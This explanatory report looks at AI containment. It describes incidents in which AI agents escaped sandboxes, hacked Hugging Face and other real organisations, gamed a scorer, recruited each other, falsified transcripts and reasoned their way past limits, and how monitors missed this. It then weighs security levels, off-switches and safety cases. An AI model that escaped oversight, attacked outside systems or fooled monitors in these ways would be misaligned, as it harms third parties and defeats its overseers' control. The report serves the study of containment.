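Several AI systems got out of their test environments in 2026 by using software flaws or connections that their operators did not know were open. None did it by persuading a gatekeeper. The table lists the five main cases. In the last one, the models had permission to go online but exceeded it, which is a milder failure than getting through a barrier.

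| Case | What the operators assumed | What went wrong | Time before they knew | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The sandbox could reach only a few approved services | The model got past the limit, after testers told it to try | Until the model emailed a researcher | The model had completed the test |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | Agents could not reach the internet or one another | A server they shared had unknown flaws | 68 days from the first message to the decisive alarm | Hugging Face contained the intrusion; OpenAI later stopped the tests |
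| Anthropic and Irregular, from January | The test machines were offline | The machines were online | About seven months in the longest case | The runs finished; in one, the model stopped its own attack |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Filters kept a training run off the internet | The filters had a gap, and the automatic shutdown failed | 15 minutes | The run stopped about two and a half hours after the alarm |
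| Anthropic's October report | Models with web access would respect its limits | Models worked round restrictions on real websites | – | Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations |

By this report's definitions, these incidents were breaches at most. None was an escape, because the models ran on their operators' own machines throughout and the operators could stop them once they knew. Neither company has reported losing any model weights.

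### A sandbox test in April

The April case is the only one in which testers asked for the breach. Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose breakout prompted Blain's proposal to verify sandbox code. According to Futurism, a simulated user told the model to escape a sandbox and then find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model escaped and reached the internet through a system that was supposed to connect only to a few predetermined services. The researcher found out from an unexpected email. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) adds that the model published online details of what it had done, without being asked.

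Anthropic explains in a footnote to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that the model's weights were on a separate, better protected system. The model showed no ability to reach them or any of the company's internal services, so Anthropic does not count this as a full escape from containment. The test resembles the exercise that Babcock and colleagues proposed, with the model in place of the security researcher. It shows what the model could do on request, but the later cases are better evidence of what models do without being asked.

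### The Hugging Face incident

The largest case began with a missing file. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. The models ran in sandboxes, many without internet access. They still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server, which supplied software and could go online to fetch more. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI had to either confine that server or be able to trust it. OpenAI trusted it, but the server had flaws the company did not know about.

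In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

- On May 12, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file it needed. Others came across such notes and wrote their own, and the server became a message board.
- On May 26, agents used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. At around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.
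- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were exchanging messages through the server, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the agents' traffic had put the server out of action, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
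- On July 8, agents got back onto the internet and started a new message board.
- Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- On July 19, another alarm led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. It connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day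 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Staff saw signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but the decisive alarm came only 68 days after the first message. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these missed signs as the main news in the technical report. Managers at Y-12 had likewise failed to connect the faults their staff reported.

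An agent that crosses barriers only to get its work done should be easy to catch, and OpenAI's agents were visible, since they crashed the server they were using. The operators had plenty of warnings but did not learn enough from them in time.

Rebuilding the server did not undo what had happened since May. The research model behind most of the break-in had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available, and its agents were online again within two days of the rebuild. On July 19, agents from another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator control. Babcock and colleagues had asked for a secure reset after each test and a barrier between tests. Both would have helped, but even a perfect hardware reset would not remove a habit that a model had learned in training.

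On the same day, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In the clean-up, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By July 23 the company had locked down the weights and believed it had shut down all its work with that family of models. It then found one more version that it had missed, and shut that down on July 29.

### What the agents were trying to do

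OpenAI asked METR and the safety research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the July message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. About 700 of the agents that used it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

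The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent.

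Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags, so they could have submitted the ones they already had, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

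The simple formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent, but these attempts were not, because an agent that found working Hugging Face credentials posted them for all the others to use. Some agents also acted as recruiters, looking for others that had almost used up their computing allowance and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. A threat of shutdown deters a system that has something to lose, but it may do little to deter a group if some members no longer do and will take the risk for the rest.

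Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was plainly unethical and left the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another hesitated, noting that it should not harm real infrastructure, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were too ready to adopt one another's goals. That weakens any plan to have one AI guard another if the two can exchange messages.

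The outside investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. Agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts. The count of messages is more reliable than the account of motives, but the motives appear repeatedly in the agents' own reasoning.

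### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. All six took place in tests built by the firm Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

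The runs made up three incidents:

- Four runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose fictional target had the same name as a real company. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. The program was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in.
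- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in records its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it could not abandon its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

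Nobody noticed any of the four incidents while they were happening. The earliest of the first three dated from April and came to light after about three months, while the January one took about seven. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the intrusion. Lampson worried about this kind of failure, in which the victim has no evidence that anything went wrong. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew that somebody had attacked it.

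Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of these tests were probably offline, so this figure doesn't show how often a model misuses an open connection. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a better idea of that rate. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. The rate may be quite different for other models and tasks. Still, the result suggests that the lack of a connection prevented much of the misuse in the earlier tests, even if people might have credited the model's good behaviour.

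### September and October

OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face incident, but the improvements were not enough, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On September 20, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the breach to a gap in network filtering.

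Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that this time monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI had become much quicker at noticing breaches, but that was still too long to leave such a system online, given that in July its agents had spread across Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI responded by pausing the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

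Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour in the October cases, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting round a restriction on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic told the White House and each of the agencies about the cases. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its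 internal evaluations.

These models were allowed online, and the limits they broke were often set by a website or a tool. The cases are weak evidence about whether a model could break through a barrier, but better evidence about the parts of containment that rely on the model obeying rules.

### Operator error or a warning shot?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", meaning that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get round technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that no person directed. It expects many other companies' models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon. This interpretation partly suits OpenAI, because a warning about where all AI is heading reflects less badly on the company than ordinary carelessness would. But it also committed the company to expensive delays, and OpenAI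 did not hide its own mistakes.

Others attribute the incidents mainly to careless operations. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still took this view of the four cases in September, writing that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its security drive that spring had not covered evaluations.

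The best evidence for this side comes from OpenAI's findings. The company had invested in programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. In these preliminary experiments, that setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

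That is a very large improvement, but it may not be enough when there are many runs. Suppose one run in 20 would attack outside systems without the safeguards, and one in 2,000 with them. At these invented rates, 20,000 runs would produce 1,000 attacks without the safeguards and ten with them, and any of the ten could post what it had found for the others. OpenAI had also switched the safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. A laboratory testing a superintelligence would have the same reason to switch them off, so its perimeter would have to hold without them.

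Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and calls the model's behaviour reckless. In July it had accepted the models' written explanation that they attacked real systems because they took them for part of the simulation. Anthropic then restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown single results without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

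The same method made the research model look worse and Opus 4.7 somewhat better. The research model had stopped its attack in the original run, but it continued in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often.

Newer models do better, but still not well. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these numbers, partly because the copy really was a simulation and the models said so before they acted. It also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the original incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that nothing was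 real.

Training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Anthropic tested a similar explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, while the company's ordinary models did not go as far. The misconfiguration therefore explains how Anthropic's models got online, but not what they did there. Both companies had a security problem and a problem with their models, and repairing the sandbox does not fix the models.

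### What carries over to a superintelligence

None of these systems was a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could presumably get through any perimeter that they did. But these perimeters were far weaker than the strongest that people could build. OpenAI's package server could reach the internet, and Irregular's machines were connected to it. None of the perimeters relied on an air gap or on a sandbox backed by a machine-checked proof. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Luuk's objection also still holds, because OpenAI's agents exploited existing flaws, and their success does not show that every system has one.

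The cases are evidence against the assumption that operators know what their perimeter consists of. OpenAI thought its agents were separate from one another, and Anthropic thought its test machines were offline. A stronger perimeter would depend just as much on operators having a correct list of what connects to what.

The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a better score, like the system in Babcock and colleagues' Super Mario example. The incident is therefore good evidence that a system can breach its boundaries without wanting to be free, but almost no evidence of what a system that wanted freedom would do. These agents wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to fool the automatic scorer but found little sign that they tried to fool human reviewers. A system that wanted to leave would have every reason to hide its plans and try to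 fool the reviewers.

Nobody can work out how often breaches happen from these cases either, because the companies chose what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic found its first three incidents after another company's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed another.

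## How strong a perimeter could be built?

The perimeters that failed in 2026 belonged to companies trying to get research done quickly. Much stronger ones exist on paper. The most detailed designs aim to stop spies from stealing AI models, which is similar to problems armies and intelligence agencies have worked on for decades. No public design for holding a superintelligence seems to be as detailed, so the anti-theft designs are the best available guide to how strong a facility could be.

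### Five levels of security for model weights

The usual security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, based on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, and sets out what it would take to stop them. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

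| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers | One thing it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – | A log of who uses the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | – | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | 2 | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
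| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | A completely isolated network |

At SL5, any copy of the weights that is not serving customers sits on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the room without supervision, and the rules on moving data stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of it out. Hardware and software come from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier, and engineers formally verify the key hardware. If something breaks, staff may not plug in an outside device to find the fault, even when customers are waiting.

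RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 its researchers thought that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that anyone who tried would probably need help from national security agencies. They gave no date for reaching it, but said some of the measures might take years. They had left out anything that depended on new science, so the main obstacles were engineering, money and willingness. Serving customers from an SL5 system was a harder problem, and they called for more research on it.

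The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker. Others thought that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a leading state that made the attack a priority. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The experts disagreed this much about human attackers, whose past operations specialists can study, so estimates for a superintelligence should be even less certain.

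Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) set out the first revision of a draft standard for AI data centres at SL5. It calls for standards that engineers can update and that interfere with productive work as little as possible. The draft doesn't show that anyone has built such a data centre. In the talk *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker mentions that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail even SL2, though the speaker expected the habit to fade.

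Weights are also easier to guard than algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. A later RAND report applies the five levels to these insights and finds them "far harder to contain" because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. If the insights leaked from a very secure facility, another group could build a similar system and keep it somewhere much less secure.

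### A scale written for thieves

RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights by people. SL3 and above should stop a disgruntled employee as well as an outside gang, but the scale doesn't include the model itself as a possible thief. A facility could therefore meet every SL5 requirement, and keep the weights in the building, while its superintelligence sent out a report that led a government into disaster.

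The scale also stops at SL5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. RAND's researchers assume that these states know methods of attack that security experts have never heard of, and they add layers of security to allow for this. Decades of espionage helped them judge how many layers to add, but there is no similar record for a superintelligence.

In other ways a contained superintelligence would be a weaker opponent than a state. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, getting an agent hired, armed break-ins and military takeover. A system inside a building cannot do any of these without outside help. It has no budget or chip factories, and if its operators catch it and shut it down, it cannot try again. SL5 would therefore probably be more than enough against some routes to a breach and do nothing about others. The measures most likely to help against both a state and a contained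 superintelligence are routine ones, such as supervised entry and strict rules on what leaves the room.

### What Gladstone AI found in American data centres

*America's Superintelligence Project* is based on a year-long investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI into what it would take to build superintelligence in a facility that China could not steal from or sabotage. Its researchers interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured data centres with former special forces soldiers to judge how well the sites would withstand an attack.

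They concluded that no such facility existed. They found major gaps in physical and computer security that would let a competent adversary easily obtain sensitive designs and compromise a national project. They also cited the reliance on Chinese-made components and on Taiwan, which makes and packages most AI chips. Moving that work to the United States would take years. They judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They pointed out that many researchers there are Chinese nationals and that the Chinese state uses family and financial ties to pressure people, including US citizens.

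Some of this is hard to check, because much of it comes from anonymous insiders and the published version has passages blacked out. In an investigation that ended in early 2024, laboratory staff had told the same team that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, which would be extraordinary if true. The public cases are more modest, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. A researcher's nationality is also poor evidence that they are a security risk. Gladstone acknowledges that most of the laboratories have since improved their security somewhat.

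Most importantly for containment, Gladstone thinks that nobody can add this kind of security to a finished data centre, and that a superintelligence project would need a new site with security built in from the start. Essential infrastructure takes years to arrive and engineers can't redesign chips quickly, so the builders would have to decide on the walls, suppliers and hardware long before they knew what the system could do. Gladstone also concedes that a superintelligence might be impossible to control in any meaningful way, however secure the building is.

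### What one laboratory runs today

OpenAI has described its perimeter in more detail than most companies, largely because the old one failed. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the new rules in August, a month before the September breach. They called for stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services, and network controls designed so that one compromised job or service could not open a way to the internet on its own.

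OpenAI then took its most capable models off the live internet during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that they now train on a cached web, meaning saved copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the day before, calls this an offline environment and covers evaluation as well as training. An agent can read saved pages but can't contact anyone through them. The pages also stay the same between runs, which makes it easier to run the repeatable tests that Babcock and colleagues wanted.

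日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November policy, describes three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the underlying computer, and a boundary in the network and cloud systems blocks the whole cluster from the internet. This last layer seems weaker than a true air gap because it depends on people configuring it correctly, while an air gap has no connection to configure. OpenAI also uses its strongest models to attack these barriers, and the models have found holes.

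If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central off-switch covers other emergencies. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The off-switch is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, most of which occurs because computers use a recently stored permission before requesting a new one. If Control Room goes down, the models' output also stops.

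That is much faster than in September, when a run continued for two and a half hours after the alarm. But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to act. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within half an hour of its monitoring detecting something worrying, and staff then had another half hour to show it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. A serious case that did not trigger the automatic stop could therefore run for an hour.

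This protection covers only part of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides it into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. OpenAI isolates models most tightly during research, because they may not have finished their safety training and because research can involve unusually large groups of agents. It once used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. 日本時事新聞 explains that when staff start to use a model for their daily work, it leaves the isolated environment and gets access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. From then on, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring. A superintelligence that its owners did not trust would have to stay at the research stage permanently.

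### When layers fail together

RAND asks for eight independent layers at SL5, and their independence is important. Suppose a perimeter has three layers, each of which fails once in every 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, all three layers fail together once in a million attempts (100 × 100 × 100). But if one in ten of the first layer's failures has a cause that also defeats the other two, the perimeter fails about once in 1,000 attempts. That is a thousand times as often, but testing each layer alone wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would still fail once in 100 attempts.

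Extra layers don't help against a cause that defeats every layer at once. Eight independent layers that each failed once in 100 attempts would all fail together once in ten million billion attempts, which is too rare to believe of anything people have built. If one first-layer failure in ten still defeated all eight, the perimeter would again fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the five extra layers would have added almost no protection. The money would be better spent on finding most of the shared causes. If only one first-layer failure in 1,000 then defeated every layer, the perimeter would fail about once in 100,000 attempts.

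Security layers often share a point of failure. One administrator may have the keys to several layers, or the same make of chip may run them all. In the Hugging Face incident, the barrier that kept OpenAI's agents off the internet and the one that kept them apart from one another both depended on the package server. OpenAI has since removed some shared services, and after September it added blocks at two independent layers.

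Barriers of different kinds should do better. A locked door and a sandbox have so little in common that a bug in one is unlikely to open the other. Still, the calculation treats failures as accidents, whereas a superintelligence that wanted to leave would look for weaknesses the layers had in common, so the one-in-ten share would be a very poor guide to its chances of escape.

### What a slow link protects

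SL4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which makes stealing a model's weights slow. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the link carries at most 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take about 231 days, and the thief would have to go unnoticed the whole time. A model ten times as large would take more than six years. Compressing the weights would shorten the time. Using several links at once would too, so the limit has to apply to the total data leaving the building.

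But the same link can carry a 300-word message, about 1,800 bytes at six bytes a word, in a fiftieth of a second. In a day it could carry the text of roughly 14,000 novels.

Even with a fast off-switch, 3.5 million bytes could get through in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's system may need to halt a model. That is less than two millionths of the weights, which would be useless to a thief, but it is enough for more than half a million words. A cap on output speed can therefore protect the weights very well while doing almost nothing to limit the model's influence on people. To limit influence, operators would have to cut the output to a few bits, as in the strictest designs for question-answering systems, or control who reads it.

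RAND's experts argued heatedly about such bandwidth caps. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. They may have disagreed about the disruption partly because they had different facilities in mind. A link of 100 kilobytes a second can deliver about 55 replies of 300 words every second, or nearly five million a day. A research group would not notice that limit, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could not operate under it.

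### What isolation costs

Each of these measures makes the system less useful or harder to run. An offline model can't check today's news or work on a live website. An isolated network slows repairs, and supervised entry takes two people's time for one person's job. RAND found that the SL4 and SL5 measures most likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture were also the most controversial among its experts.

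OpenAI said that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its perimeter is still well short of SL5, and the systems inside it are far from superintelligent. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, so monitoring $100 million of work would cost roughly another $20 million. The company also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

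Companies have a good reason to pay for part of this perimeter without being told to, because preventing the theft of a model's weights protects their investment. They have no similar incentive to limit what the system sends out, since its output is what customers pay for. Left to themselves, companies will therefore tend to guard against theft and neglect the system's influence on the outside world, which may be the more important risk with a superintelligence.

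Competition makes the problem worse. Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* cites a former OpenAI researcher who said the company's leaders knew about foreign spying but feared that better security would make them fall behind. The researcher admitted this was a guess, and it dates from before OpenAI accepted the delays of 2026. But Gladstone's own proposals reflect the same pressure. It wants the most secure AI facility ever built, but it also says that testing whether people can control the system should be balanced against the need to move faster than China.

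Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it rated a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework behind its risk ratings. Even so, a laboratory that kept its best model offline would face pressure from investors while less careful competitors sold theirs.

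## How could anyone know that a perimeter would hold?

A company that took all these measures would still not know whether its perimeter could hold a superintelligence. It would need to find out before putting one inside, because testing the perimeter with a real superintelligence could let it escape. No superintelligence exists yet, so the evidence has to come from weaker attackers, meaning people and current AI models. Builders of nuclear reactors face a milder version of this problem, since they can't melt down a reactor to check that its concrete shell will contain a meltdown. They base their safety case on calculations, tests of the parts and experience with similar plants, and a regulator decides whether to accept it.

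### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A written argument of this kind is called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as structured and defensible, which leaves it open to challenge from people outside the project. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future regulation, and to encourage AI companies to write and share them.

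A safety case consists of a claim, an argument, evidence and assumptions. Suppose the claim is that no data can leave a building over a network. The argument might be that data needs a connection and the building has none. The evidence would be a record of engineers tracing the building's cables, and the assumption would be that they found them all. Anthropic made a similar assumption in 2026, when it wrongly believed that its test machines were offline. If that assumption had been written down, a reader could have asked who had checked it.

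Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, with everything the designers are responsible for inside it. If the boundary is too tight, nobody deals with the risks left out, and if it is too wide, the designers have to answer for things they cannot control. The engineers also state the conditions under which the system should be safe. A driverless car, for example, might have a safety case for motorways in daylight but not for mountain tracks in snow.

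Both steps are difficult for a containment facility. The boundary has to include the staff, the suppliers and probably the owners, because a breach could come through any of them, yet the designers cannot control what the owners decide. The operating conditions have to include the AI itself, whose abilities nobody has measured. A containment case would be mostly about an adversary, but Long adds that safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use, not from someone trying to defeat it.

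Long concludes that applying these methods to advanced AI runs into unsolved scientific problems, the ones researchers study as "agent foundations", the theory of goal-directed systems. These problems seem to be less of an obstacle to verifying the walls than to verifying the AI. Nobody needs a theory of agency to show that a building has no outside cable. But it is hard to see how anyone could show that the staff are safe from persuasion without knowing a good deal about what the system can do.

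### What OpenAI asks for

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on these guidelines, lists three technical subjects that the documents should cover:

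- **Alignment training.** Developers should review the training data and the scoring, repair training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** They should strengthen both the sandbox and the infrastructure under it, attack both continually, and keep records of every run in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

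The guidelines also have someone from another team look for flaws in the case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the arguments, and OpenAI should have a plan to pause all affected training immediately if a new flaw might invalidate the case.

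These rules might have helped in June, when the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A written dissent is useful because it makes someone responsible for looking for what the others missed. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A new airliner mostly resembles earlier ones, so its makers can draw on decades of flights. The step from current models to a superintelligence would be much larger. By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process, with a review as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. There seems to be no public safety case for a facility meant to hold a superintelligence.

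### What a containment case would have to claim

Such a case would need at least the claims below. The last column marks where it would rest on assumption alone.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Does it rest on assumption alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The operators know everything that connects to the facility | Inspections by people who did not build it | No |
| The sandbox does what its specification requires | A machine-checked proof | No, provided that tests show the hardware behaves as the proof assumes |
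| No covert channel carries useful information out | Measurements of known channels | Yes, for channels nobody has thought of |
| Alarms and off-switches work in time | Unannounced drills | Partly, because drills cannot show how a superintelligence would interfere |
| The staff will not let the system out | Studies of persuasion by current models | Yes, for a much more persuasive system |
| The output will not lead its users into disaster | Proofs, code checks and experiments | Yes, for advice that nobody can check |
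| The owners will keep the facility shut | Laws and outside inspections | Partly, because laws and owners change |
| The attackers in the tests were as capable as the system inside | None | Yes |

The last claim is close to false by definition, since a superintelligence would outperform any tester. A containment case can avoid relying on it only where the evidence doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, as with a proof about the sandbox or the removal of a cable. Designers should therefore rely on proofs and physical separation wherever they can, and use tests only for claims that have no better evidence, which include most claims about people.

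### Attacks by current models

Tests can still reveal flaws that designers miss. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its strongest models had found weaknesses even in hardened isolation, although it had told the models to look and had sometimes given them documentation.

A red team can prove that a perimeter has flaws, but if it finds none, the perimeter may be sound or the team may not have been good enough. Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30, of which the two teams have found 25 and missed about five.

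This method assumes that all the flaws are about equally easy to find. A flaw that only a superintelligence could find would appear on neither list, so the estimate would leave it out. The method is good for catching careless testing, but it can't reliably estimate the danger from a much better attacker.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that let researchers compare models. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models could break out of containers, a common type of sandbox. It found that the best models reliably exploited common configuration mistakes but never solved the hardest tasks. Within two months, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, which scored too high for the benchmark to measure its full ability. The newer models had 40 times the text budget of the original ones, so some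 of the improvement may have come from longer runs.

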